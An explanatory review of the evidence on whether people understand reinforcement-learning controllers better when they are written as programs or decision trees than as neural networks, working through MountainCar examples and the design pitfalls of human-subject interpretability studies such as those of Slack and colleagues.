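# Do people understand a learned controller better as code than as a neural network? The evidence and how it is measured

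## Controllers written as code and as neural networks

A controller decides what a machine or a simulated character does next, for example which way to push a car or which factory job to run first. Reinforcement learning methods find a controller by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers in that field call the controller a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every state. The state is what the controller observes at one moment, such as a car's position and velocity, and the action is its response, such as a push to the left.

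Engineers can store such a rule in several forms. A neural policy, the usual form today, is a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer using weights learned in training, and typically outputs a score for each action. A programmatic policy is a program, such as a few if-else rules, or loops in a small language built for the task. A decision-tree policy selects an action through a branching series of tests on the state. A tree also counts as a program, since anyone can rewrite it as nested if-else statements.

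Much of the interest in writing controllers as programs rests on the belief that people understand programs better than neural networks. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes the practical problem for designers, who have trouble understanding a decision, changing one rule or imposing a constraint when behaviour is stored in network weights. Networks are said to lack "interpretability", which *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) defines as a person's ability to understand, explain and predict what a policy does. Under that definition, the belief is an empirical claim that an experiment with participants could disprove.

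### Two routes to a readable policy

One way to get a controller written as code is to search for a program directly, as Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) did in *Scheduling That Speaks* for job-shop scheduling, the problem of ordering jobs on factory machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. They first defined a small language in which a program is either one of five standard dispatching rules, such as shortest processing time first, or an if-else statement whose two branches are also programs. Each "if" compares a weighted sum of five summary quantities, such as the share of machines that are free, with zero.

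The search starts from a random program. It repeatedly replaces a branch with a random new one to get a batch of neighbouring programs. It tunes each neighbour's weights with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to guess which values to try next. The best program in the batch becomes the next starting point. The search uses no neural network at any stage.

The other route is distillation, which means fitting a simpler policy to imitate a trained neural one. It is appealing because training works well on networks, where a small change in a weight makes a small change in behaviour, and badly on programs, where one edit can change the behaviour completely. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to run the trained network (the teacher), record each state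 it visits and the action it takes there, and fit a tree or a linear rule (the student) to those pairs.

Fitting a student controller once to examples of a neural network teacher's actions is called "behaviour cloning". Small errors lead the student into states the teacher never visited, where it has no examples to follow. An algorithm called DAgger addresses this by letting the student control the system while the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the correct action. The student is then refitted to the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues on classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced better students than behaviour cloning did. The student is still a copy, so a person can learn about the original network by reading it only to the extent that the two choose the same actions. Researchers call the share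 of states in which they do the copy's fidelity.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) combined the two routes in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, which many later papers cite for the idea. They trained a network to drive in a car-racing simulator, then searched for a program whose outputs stayed close to the network's. A human-written template, the "sketch", restricted the search to programs that switch between standard feedback formulas. Without the template, a twelve-hour search found no program that could finish the race. The programs found with the template drove more slowly than the network (about 62 seconds a lap against 54 on the easier track), but they completed laps on four unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed.

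### One policy in three lines

A policy written as code may still be hard to read, however it was produced, as even a very small example shows. In MountainCar, a standard practice task, a car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of the right-hand one. Its engine is too weak to drive it straight up the slope, so the car must rock back and forth to build up speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the possible actions are to push left, push right, or not push.

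Kohler and colleagues print a distilled linear policy for this task as ordinary Python. The core of it is three lines of arithmetic, given here with plain names where the original has `y0`, `y1`, `y2`, `s[0]` and `s[1]`:

```
left    =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
no_push = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
right   = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054
```

The rest of the code takes the action with the highest score. Put the car at position -0.5, close to the bottom of the valley, and try three velocities (negative means rolling left):

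| Velocity | Score for left | Score for no push | Score for right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.02 | 0.707 | -0.979 | 0.271 | push left |
| 0.02 | -0.526 | -0.076 | 0.600 | push right |
| 0.07 | -2.068 | 1.054 | 1.012 | do not push |

The first two rows make sense: the policy pushes the way the car is already rolling, which is how one builds up a swing. The third is a surprise, and nothing on the surface of the code announces it. To find where the behaviour changes, fix the position at -0.5, so that each score depends on the velocity *v* alone:

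- left: 0.0905 - 30.830*v*
- no push: -0.5275 + 22.592*v*
- right: 0.4355 + 8.237*v*

Left and right tie when 39.067*v* = -0.345, so at *v* ≈ -0.009. Right and no push tie when 14.355*v* = 0.963, so at *v* ≈ 0.067. At this position, the policy therefore pushes left if the velocity is below -0.009, pushes right if it is between -0.009 and 0.067, and does not push if it is higher. Neither threshold appears in the program, so a reader has to solve for them, and they hold only for this position. At position 0 the thresholds are 0.013 and 0.048. At position -1 the upper threshold is about 0.087, which the car can never reach because the simulator caps its speed at 0.07.

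So a person can work out any single action from these lines with a calculator and still have little idea what the car will do in general. The scheduling programs of Hu and colleagues have the same problem. Their printed example has only two conditions, but each is a weighted sum of five quantities, and the value at which one quantity changes the decision depends on the other four.

Code can also show its thresholds directly. The MountainCar program that Verma and colleagues print takes action 0 if the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and otherwise takes action 2. In the task's standard numbering, 0 means left and 2 means right, so the program as printed would push against the car's motion and keep it in the valley. That would earn the minimum score of -200, but the reported averages for the two versions of their method are about -108 and -144. Either the printed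 action codes are swapped or the numbering was different. A reader can catch this discrepancy from the code, which is a small point in favour of this style of program.

In a third MountainCar study, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled a neural policy into a decision tree without limiting its size. Before pruning, the tree had as many as 340 leaves, the end points that each correspond to an action. It scored almost the same as the neural policy (-102 against -101). All three of these policies are programs for the same toy problem, but they are unlikely to be equally readable.

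### Readable by construction

Verma and colleagues did not test their programs on readers because they considered interpretability a qualitative metric that "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". They counted neural networks as uninterpretable because the policy sits inside a black box, and they described their own policies as "compact and human-readable by construction". On this view, the designer ensures readability in advance by choosing a language and a template that permit only readable programs.

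This claim has some merit. Their program for the car's accelerator receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two, engine speed and distance from the middle of the track. Anyone can see this by reading the program, but not by reading the thousands of weights in a network. Knowing this, the researchers could choose which two sensors to break when they tested how the car coped with broken sensors. But they had designed the language themselves. A newcomer would have to know what the feedback formula does and notice that the program's two long branches are identical except for one constant, which is 0.44 in one and 0.40 in the other. Calling programs understandable "by construction" assumes, without testing, that newcomers can do this.

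Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) raised that objection in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, writing that nobody had systematically evaluated whether programmatic policies are interpretable. Papers usually printed a program and asserted that it was interpretable, probably because a proper study needs human programmers and takes time and money. They also pointed out that a neural network is itself a program, written in a language whose instructions add layers and nodes, so being a program doesn't by itself make a policy readable.

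The MountainCar policy is both a neural network and a Python program. Its three lines compute three weighted sums and choose the largest, which is what a neural network with no hidden layers does. Kohler and colleagues also wrote networks with hidden layers as plain sequential Python, so that they could measure them in the same way as trees.

Verma and colleagues claimed only that programs from a restricted language are readable, and their search preferred the program with fewer "if" statements when two had nearly equal lap times. This rules out a neural network simply rewritten as code. But the claim then depends entirely on the choice of language, and someone still has to check that people can read the programs it allows.

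According to Kohler and colleagues, Zachary Lipton argued in his 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a compact network may be easier for a person to grasp than a very deep tree. To find one action in a balanced tree with 340 leaves, a reader follows a single path of eight or nine comparisons, which is tedious but easy. To understand the whole tree, the reader must understand 339 separate tests. The linear policy has only nine constants, but every one matters for every action. Which is easier to understand depends on the reader's task and probably also varies between readers.

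### How far anyone has checked

The 2026 papers mostly do not test their claims of interpretability on people. Hu and colleagues call their scheduling programs human-readable and editable, and support this with a printed example and a language model's explanation of it, but they report no test on human readers. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves in a tree as a stand-in for interpretability, and say that controlled user studies are still needed to show whether it tracks human understanding. They also state that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies, but they cite only a position paper on classification models and Lipton's essay, so the claim is less well supported than it appears.

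Few studies give some people a policy as code and others the same policy as a network. Recent studies with participants tend not to make this comparison. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) showed 50 people a decision tree distilled from a network that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them to work out the tree's action in selected states. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a nearly identical study with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. Both studies asked participants to trace the policy only as a tree, so even good results cannot show that participants would have done worse with a network.

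The tree in the Ms. Pac-Man studies also doesn't fit a strict division between code and networks, because its inputs come from a neural network. Its tests look like "is feature 13 at most 0.81?", where feature 13 is one of 16 numbers the network extracts from the screen image. The feature has no name or stated meaning, so a participant can follow the branches correctly and reach the right action without learning whether the policy was avoiding a ghost or chasing a piece of fruit.

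## Tasks and scores that measure understanding

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes following a model's steps from knowing what they mean. A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Even a short decision tree is not decomposable if it uses unnamed inputs such as "feature 13".

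Simulatability can mean two things, as the 340-leaf tree illustrates. Lipton distinguished the work of computing one output from the size of the whole model. Experiments mostly test whether people can work out single outputs, probably because each has a right answer that a researcher can check.

*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that there is no standard way to measure how well people can work out a model's output. It counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas earlier researchers had measured how far a person's estimate was from the true output of a linear model. The choice of measure matters for a controller because a small numerical error can change the action. When the MountainCar policy chooses not to push at a velocity of 0.07, that option scores only 0.042 higher than "push right". A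 reader whose estimate is off by 0.05 has made only a small error but may still name the wrong action.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, the people who would use a system do their real work with it, such as doctors making diagnoses. A human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants and instead measures a property of the model, such as the size of a decision tree. To evaluate the scheduling programs of Hu and colleagues at these three levels, researchers might have factory planners decide when to overrule a program, have online volunteers predict which job it will pick, and count the conditions it contains.

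Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluating interpretability without human participants was most appropriate once earlier experiments had shown that people understand the type of model being evaluated. They also accepted it when a method is immature or a human study would be unethical. Research on explaining learned policies, known as explainable reinforcement learning, still usually omits human participants. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in the field, of which only 16 included a user study.

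Ringer and Tokic rely on automatic scores even while pruning their tree. After each edit, they measure the tree's reward and some interpretability proxies, and they keep the edit only if the result is no worse according to a statistical test. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), which describes policies as logical rules, proposes "user-independent" metrics.

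### How to pass a test without understanding the policy

Researchers who do recruit participants most often show them a state and ask what the policy will do next. People can do well on this task just by knowing the game. For example, someone who has never seen the code for the linear MountainCar policy, but knows that the car needs to build up a swing, might guess that the policy always pushes in the direction the car is rolling. With the car at position -0.5 and test velocities spread evenly over the possible range of -0.07 to 0.07, that guess is right over 91% of the time. It fails only when the car is rolling left more slowly than 0.009 or right faster than 0.067, so the same person would score zero on a test made up only of those states.

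Participants can also copy the answer from the explanation. LIME, a method that approximates a model near one input with a weighted sum, prints a predicted probability next to the weights, and the probability usually reveals the output. To prevent copying, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. They also chose test inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Otherwise a participant asked how a model would classify a film review could judge the review and ignore the model. A policy has no list of true labels, but a researcher can get a similar effect by including many states in which the policy does something a sensible player wouldn't.

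In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) designed the tasks so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. The rules described the food preferences and medical treatments of imaginary aliens, with a new alien for every question.

Participants who watch a policy but never see its rule can predict its actions by assuming it will repeat itself. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) showed 25 people the first 20 steps of a trajectory and asked them to predict the next five actions. It used the same setup to test how well people predict characters that follow a script. The researchers worried that their own prediction algorithm might do well by exploiting repetitive patterns. A person could do the same, for example by predicting that a character will keep walking back and forth without knowing what would make it stop.

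What-if questions are harder to answer without understanding, but researchers use the term for two tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim meant asking people what must change in the input to get a different output. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the researcher changes the input and the participant predicts the new output. In this second task, "it stays the same" is often a safe answer, because a small change seldom crosses a threshold. Hase and Bansal therefore chose changes that had an even chance of altering the output.

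When participants choose the change themselves in a what-if task, they can succeed by making a very large one. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave 340 people either a decision tree (rules) or a weighted sum (weights) as an explanation of a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into two types. In the what-if part, participants were asked to flip the network's answer by moving one slider as little as possible, but the accuracy score counted every flip, however far they moved the slider. When the researchers simulated participants with a computer model of human reasoning, bigger moves produced higher accuracy.

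Answering what-if questions also takes patience. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of software that recommends things to groups of people, participants took an average of nearly two minutes on each what-if question and about 50 seconds on each plain prediction. The what-if questions required several predictions in a row, so one mistake could make the answer wrong.

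In a verification task, the researcher names an action and asks whether the policy would take it. Lage and colleagues used this task alongside prediction and what-if questions. Random guessing scores 50% on average, and participants can do better by rejecting any action that looks implausible. The wrong actions therefore need to be plausible, such as ones the policy takes in a neighbouring state.

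Finding a fault seems closer to real work, and *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats it as a separate outcome from predicting a model's output. In the group-recommendation study, participants were more accurate at finding faults than at the other two tasks, but the fault questions had two possible answers and the others had at least four. Participants can catch every fault by calling everything faulty, so scores must penalise false alarms. They can also notice bad behaviour without locating its cause. For example, anyone watching the MountainCar program whose action codes appear to be swapped would see the car get stuck, but only someone reading the code would suspect the cause.

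Participants can often complete an editing task without understanding the existing rule, even though editing seems to demand the most understanding. For example, if asked to stop the linear MountainCar policy from ever coasting, they can add a line at the end that replaces "no push" with "push right", without working out when the car used to coast. Given a simulator and enough time, they can also change constants at random until something works. A stricter test would limit the number of trial runs and check that the policy still behaves as before wherever the task didn't call for a change. Comparing code with networks is awkward on this task because a neural policy has no line to edit. Participants given the network would need a retraining tool, and their results would depend heavily on how good the tool was.

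The last common task is to choose the better of two policies. Towers and colleagues describe an experiment by Septon and colleagues in which participants chose between two agents trained on different reward functions. If people can see how well each agent performs, they can choose the one that survives longer or scores more without knowing how either makes decisions.

Towers and colleagues used a related task, asking 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. One explanation showed the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps. With this explanation, people identified the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone.

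### Correcting for lucky guesses

Raw accuracy can look impressive when one action dominates. Suppose a policy turns left in 80% of the test states and right in the rest, and a reader predicts 85% of its actions correctly. Always answering "left" would have scored 80%. The reader had 20 percentage points to gain and gained five, which is a quarter of the possible improvement:

(85 - 80) / (100 - 80) = 0.25

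A coin-toss baseline would give the same reader a much higher score, (85 - 50) / (100 - 50), or 70%. Always guessing the most common action is the fairer baseline if participants could have noticed how common that action is, for instance from feedback after each answer.

The corrected figure can still hide poor performance on less common actions. On a test of 100 states with 80 left turns and 20 right turns, a reader who gets 78 lefts and 7 rights correct scores 85%, the same as a reader who gets 68 lefts and 17 rights correct. But the first reader has mostly learned to say "left" and misses about two thirds of the right turns. On a test with equal numbers of each, their expected scores would be about 66% and 85%. It's therefore best to balance the actions in advance, or at least to report accuracy for each action separately. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*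 (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) did the former with yes-or-no outputs.

### Time, confidence and ratings

Besides accuracy, researchers usually record how long each answer takes. Response time is easy to measure, but Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call it "very noisy". In one condition of the group-recommendation study, predictions took an average of 58.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 114.2 seconds, so a few people must have taken very long or left the page open. A short time can mean that the policy was clear or that the participant gave up. Towers and colleagues found no significant difference in time between right and wrong answers for three of their four explanations. For the fourth, right answers took longer.

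Confidence is useful mainly in combination with accuracy, since a confident mistake is usually worse than a hesitant one. Tambwekar and Gombolay combine the two in a single score by weighting each answer by confidence. Ratings of ease, understanding or trust are easier to collect because they need no right answer. Trust is a strange measure of comprehension, though, because a participant who understood a bad policy perfectly ought to give it the lowest rating. On the scale that Qian and colleagues used with their decision tree, that rating is "I would not rely on this model's decisions at all".

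The best-known evidence against relying on ratings comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave its view and explained it with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, people made the decision themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendation and explanations.

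The people predicting the AI were right 64% of the time with either explanation, and 62% of them preferred the photographs. Among those making real decisions, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, this second group was right 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% with the lists, so most of this group preferred the explanation that made them worse at catching mistakes. Results from the prediction task did not show this difference between the explanations.

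The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that the results of the two experiments differ because the tasks require different amounts of effort. A person predicting the AI must study the explanation, while someone deciding about a meal can skip it and accept the recommendation. Thinking aloud also seemed to change the outcome. Of 11 people who did so while making real decisions, eight preferred the photographs, as in the prediction experiment.

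This is a problem for much of the evidence on policies, since predicting the next action is the kind of artificial task that Buçinca and colleagues warn about. An operator who must decide when to take over from a controller may never read its code. However, Buçinca and colleagues' two experiments, both about food, show only that results from artificial tasks can fail to carry over to real decisions. They give little evidence of how often that happens.

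The doubt about ratings has more support. Hase and Bansal asked 32 students to rate explanations from 1 to 7 and then predict the model's output on a changed input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between -2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. Hase and Bansal cautioned that this does not prove that ratings and accuracy are unrelated.

Gyevnar and Towers extended the complaint to explainable reinforcement learning. They proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as predicting actions or goals, and keeping ratings as a record of preference. Towers and colleagues then tried this with the four-goal task, where guessing gives 25%. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for how well it helped them understand the goal:

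| Explanation of the agent | Correct goals | Understanding rating |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Expected future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence about as well as the video, but they scored barely above chance with it. They liked the expected rewards least, yet had their second-best scores with them. When people were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right only 21% of the time.

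Confidence ratings sometimes track accuracy. With the videos, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones (excluding five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were correct). But researchers have to measure accuracy to know whether confidence tracks it, and then they have little need for the rating as a substitute.

### When people read a copy of the network

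A high score can also reflect understanding of the wrong policy. Participants in the Ms. Pac-Man studies had to match the tree, which is a suitable test if the tree will play the game. If the network plays instead, participants' errors in matching the tree combine with the tree's errors in imitating the network.

Suppose a reader predicts a distilled policy correctly 90% of the time, and its fidelity to the original network is 80%. There are two possible actions, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reader predicts the network correctly in two cases:

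- The reader is right about the copy and the copy matches the network: 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.
- The reader is wrong about the copy and the copy differs from the network, so the two errors cancel: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

The total is 74%. With more actions, two errors are less likely to produce the same action, and the figure drops towards 72%. Without independence, the two-action figure could be anywhere from 70%, if the errors never coincide, to 90%, if the reader only goes wrong where the copy does. The high end is conceivable, because a reader who falls back on common sense may predict what the network does. The only way to know is to score the answers against the network as well.

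Fidelity needs the same correction for guessing as human accuracy does. If a network turns left in 80% of states, a one-line program that always turns left has a fidelity of 80%. People would easily understand that program, but they would learn almost nothing from it about when the network turns right.

What-if questions make the problem worse. Gyevnar and Towers expect decision trees to be good for them, because people can try out a changed state in their heads. But in the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people flipped the network's answer about a wine in only 26.8% of trials with rules, compared with 43.6% with weights (for mushrooms there was no significant difference). The researchers had selected the test inputs so that each explanation agreed with the network on 90% of them, but this did not ensure agreement on inputs that participants then altered. A participant could move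 a wine across the tree's threshold without crossing the network's boundary. The researchers' simulations suggest that this happened often.

### Choices that can decide the result

The choice of test items alone can change a result. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), 30 people read short traces of a game character's actions and chose which of two personality descriptions had produced each one. They were right 68% of the time overall, but at least 80% of answers were correct on 15 of the 30 traces, and fewer than 40% were correct on five. A researcher could make the same policy look readable or misleading by choosing among those traces. Drawing states from ordinary runs of a policy represents its usual behaviour fairly, but may leave out the rare states that matter most for safety.

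Scores also depend on whether participants can see the policy while they answer. In the mushroom task run by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, participants who had learned from rules predicted 78.7% of the network's answers with the tree in view and 63.9% from memory. Those who had learned from weights did about equally well either way, scoring 65.6% with the explanation in view. In the memory test on wines, weights beat rules by 72.3% to 63.9%. The wines and mushrooms differ in other ways too (the mushroom data suit a tree better), but testing only memory probably puts rules at a disadvantage. Keeping code in view is usually more realistic, since a programmer checking a controller has the file open.

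A calculator helps most with formats that involve arithmetic. Bin Rawshan and colleagues saw people use weights either by estimating the sum or by just looking for the most influential attribute. In their simulations of the wine task, estimating the sum got 48.1% right, no better than guessing, while looking for the most influential attribute got 73.3%. The numbers in the wine data were too big for mental arithmetic, but anyone with a calculator could have computed the sum exactly. Slack and colleagues gave participants worksheets that broke a network down into single multiplications and additions, and let them finish the calculation in a search engine. For the what-if question, they showed people their earlier working but gave them no blank worksheet. People could therefore answer the first question by following instructions, while the what-if question favored those who had understood how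 the numbers combined.

The most important choice is what the network group gets to see. A program is already something to read, but there is no natural way to show a person a network, so each experimenter has to invent one. Each option turns the comparison with code into a different question:

| What the network group gets | What a win for the code group would show |
|---|---|
| The weights, with or without a worksheet | The program takes less work to calculate by hand |
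| A simplified network or a distilled copy | The program is easier to read than that simplified version |
| Video of the policy in action | Reading the rule helps more than watching the results |
| An added explanation, such as a heat map | The program is more useful than that particular explanation |
| Nothing | Some information about a policy is better than none |

Showing people the weights seems the most literal way to present a network, but the network has to be tiny, because nobody can work through thousands of weights in an experiment. Slack and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of three nodes. Giving the network group nothing favors code too much. Hase and Bansal used a better baseline, in which people see examples of the model's inputs and outputs without explanations. Video shows how the actions play out over time, which code does not. A fair comparison would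 let the code group watch the same video, so that the program is the only difference.

How well people understand a network can depend heavily on which explanation they are given. Towers and colleagues tested four explanations of the same trained networks, and people's accuracy ranged from below chance with heat maps to more than twice chance with videos. If an experiment compared a program with the heat maps, people would probably score much higher with the program, mostly because the heat maps help so little.

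## Experiments in which people work out the action by hand

In their 2019 experiment, Slack and colleagues had 1,000 people calculate by hand the outputs of a neural network and two models that are easier to read. The participants came from Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for online studies, and needed a high-school education but no knowledge of machine learning. They earned $3.50 for a task that pilot tests suggested would take 20 to 30 minutes. The analysis covers the 930 who got a simple addition right and said at the end that they had tried their best to answer correctly.

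Each participant used three models in random order: a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of "yes". All three models output yes or no for a short list of numbers, such as *a* = -85 and *b* = -17. The numbers had no meaning, so participants could not rely on knowledge of the subject. The researchers invented four data sets with two, two, three and five inputs, simple enough for every model to classify the test data perfectly.

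No participant saw the same data set twice. This kept people from reusing remembered answers, but it also meant that each person's tree and network solved different problems, so the comparison depends on the data sets being spread evenly across participants.

The researchers also rotated three of the four data sets, which tilts the boundary between "yes" and "no" so that it depends on a combination of inputs. This puts the tree at a disadvantage because it tests one input at a time and can only approximate a sloping line with a staircase of small steps. One example tree has a path of ten tests even though there are only two inputs.

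### What the worksheets asked for

Participants saw the tree as a flow chart and the other two models as the worksheets described earlier. According to a footnote in the paper, the network has one hidden layer of three nodes, but the printed worksheet has two such layers. At each node, the participant multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. With two inputs, the network worksheet requires 18 multiplications (six for the first layer, nine for the second and three for the output), compared with two for logistic regression.

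Both worksheets end with an unnecessary step. Participants had to put the final total into the formula 1 / (1 + 2.7^(-total)) and answer "yes" if the result was 0.5 or more. This happens exactly when the total is zero or more, so they could have answered from the total alone. Participants who didn't notice this could make a mistake in a calculation that readers of the tree didn't have to do.

After the original question, participants answered a what-if question in which one input changed slightly. In the printed network example, *a* goes from -85 to -89. The participant has only the earlier working to go on, which is enough here. The three totals in the second layer were -0.83, -221.19 and -85.06, so all three nodes passed on zero. Changing *a* to -89 pushes two of these totals further below zero and leaves the third unchanged, because all its weights are zero. The output therefore stays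 at "no". A participant who saw that the zeros kept earlier values from affecting the output could answer at once, while one who had only followed the instructions would have to guess or redo the sums on scrap paper.

The what-if question was a different task for people reading the tree, because they could start again at the top of the flow chart with the new number, which takes a few seconds. This probably explains part of the tree's advantage on the question.

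### Results for the three models

The researchers balanced the test inputs so that a person who guessed, or who always said that the answer stayed the same, would be right half the time on each question. Random guessing would get both questions right 25% of the time. These are the numbers of correct answers out of 930:

| Question | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
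| Original input | 717 (77.1%) | 592 (63.7%) | 556 (59.8%) |
| What-if | 719 (77.3%) | 579 (62.3%) | 499 (53.7%) |
| Both correct | 594 (63.9%) | 425 (45.7%) | 337 (36.2%) |

People did much better with the tree in every row, and the differences are far too large to be chance. A fault in the survey lost the data for two of the 32 tree inputs, but that could hardly account for such large differences. With the correction for guessing used earlier, people made 54% of the possible improvement over chance with the tree on the original input, 27% with the logistic regression and 20% with the network. On the what-if question, they made 55%, 25% and 7%. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, Slack and colleagues could not distinguish the network's what-if score from guessing.

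Even with the tree, nearly a quarter of answers to a yes-or-no question were wrong, which is a high error rate for a format that people often call self-explanatory. The participants were paid volunteers, many of whom had probably never seen a decision tree, and programmers might do much better.

On the original input, people did only slightly better with the logistic regression than with the network, and the difference was not significant after the correction. Many controller programs also consist largely of weighted sums. The linear MountainCar policy has three, and every condition in the scheduling programs of Hu and colleagues is a weighted sum. Tracing these programs therefore takes the same kind of work as the logistic regression. If the result carries over, people would work out a single action from such a program about as accurately as from a very small network, and the program would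 have a clearer advantage only on what-if questions.

People did better on the network's what-if question if they had calculated the original output correctly. Of the 556 who had, 337 (61%) got the what-if question right, compared with 162 (43%) of the 374 who hadn't. Guessing would give about 50% in both groups. It seems that some people who calculated correctly could reason about the change, and that people who made mistakes in their working carried them forward. Some of the 556 must have guessed the original output, so the figure for those who really calculated it is probably higher than 61%. An overall score close to chance therefore doesn't mean that nobody understood the network.

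With the tree, 83% of people who got the original question right also got the what-if question right, as did 59% of those who got the original wrong. A mistake on the original question was less likely to carry over with the tree, presumably because people traced a new path instead of relying on their old one.

Participants also took much longer to work out the network's output, in some cases more than half an hour. Slack and colleagues suspect that they kept going because they feared losing their pay, so people without that incentive would probably give up sooner. The 60% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what people would achieve with a network in ordinary work.

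### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues also tested whether a number computed without participants could predict how people would do. They chose the operation count, the number of steps a computer takes to run the model on a particular input. Before collecting data, they registered their predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose.

Each test in a tree takes three operations: the computer looks up a number, checks whether it has reached the end of a branch and compares the input with a threshold. The end point takes two more, for the look-up and the check, so a path with *d* tests takes 3*d* + 2 operations. In the researchers' example, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. The count for a tree depends on the input because some paths are longer than others, whereas a logistic regression and a network use every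 weight each time, so their counts are the same for every input.

As predicted, people took longer when there were more operations, most clearly on the original input. This isn't surprising, because people had to carry out the operations one by one on the worksheets.

As predicted, people made more mistakes on longer paths through trees, but accuracy showed no clear trend among logistic regressions or among networks. The researchers suggest that the range of counts may have been too narrow, or that some participants never understood the worksheets, adding noise. Another possibility is that the length of the calculation matters less for these models. The experiment had too few different counts to settle this, because the count for these two types depends only on the number of inputs.

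The more serious problem is that every network had a higher operation count than every logistic regression. If people do worse with the network, the cause could be the length of the calculation or something particular to networks, such as the way one layer feeds the next. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but Slack and colleagues showed them no tree or logistic regression of that length because it might have been too big to display. By the formula above, a matching tree would need a path of 33 tests.

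Matching the counts would not fully solve the problem either, because operations that are equal for a computer can differ in difficulty for a person. Checking whether a branch has ended and multiplying 206.54 by -1.02 each count as one operation, but a person can do the first at a glance. A person would almost certainly find 100 operations of tree-reading easier than 100 operations of network arithmetic, even if both models were equally easy to understand.

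By operation count, the linear MountainCar policy described earlier is easier to work out by hand than the 340-leaf tree, but the experiment gives no evidence that such counts can rank a weighted sum against a tree. The experiment's clearest result is that people were more accurate with trees. To find one action, the linear policy needs six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, two comparisons and six look-ups of the position or velocity, about 20 operations in all. The tree, if balanced, needs eight or nine tests, or 26 to 29 operations.

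These results are also only indirect evidence on whether code makes controllers easier to understand. The models were classifiers that gave one answer about one list of numbers and did not control anything, such as a car or a pole. Participants saw the tree only as a diagram. People may be slower when it is written as code, because they have to match up "else" branches, or faster if they are used to programming.

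### A policy that balances a pole

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva, Killian and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to that question because it used controllers. The task was cart-pole, in which a policy keeps a hinged pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and speed of rotation.

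Silva and colleagues had found a way to train a decision tree directly, without distilling it from a network. They began with soft tests, which blend the results of both branches, so that they could train the tree by small adjustments, as with a network. After training, they turned each soft test into a sharp one that compares a single input with a threshold. They also made rule lists, in which each rule either gives an action or passes the state to the next rule. A rule list is the closest thing to code in this experiment because it resembles a chain of "if" and "else if" statements.

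Both resulting policies could balance a pole. Out of a maximum of 500 points, the tree averaged 499.5 and the rule list 414.4.

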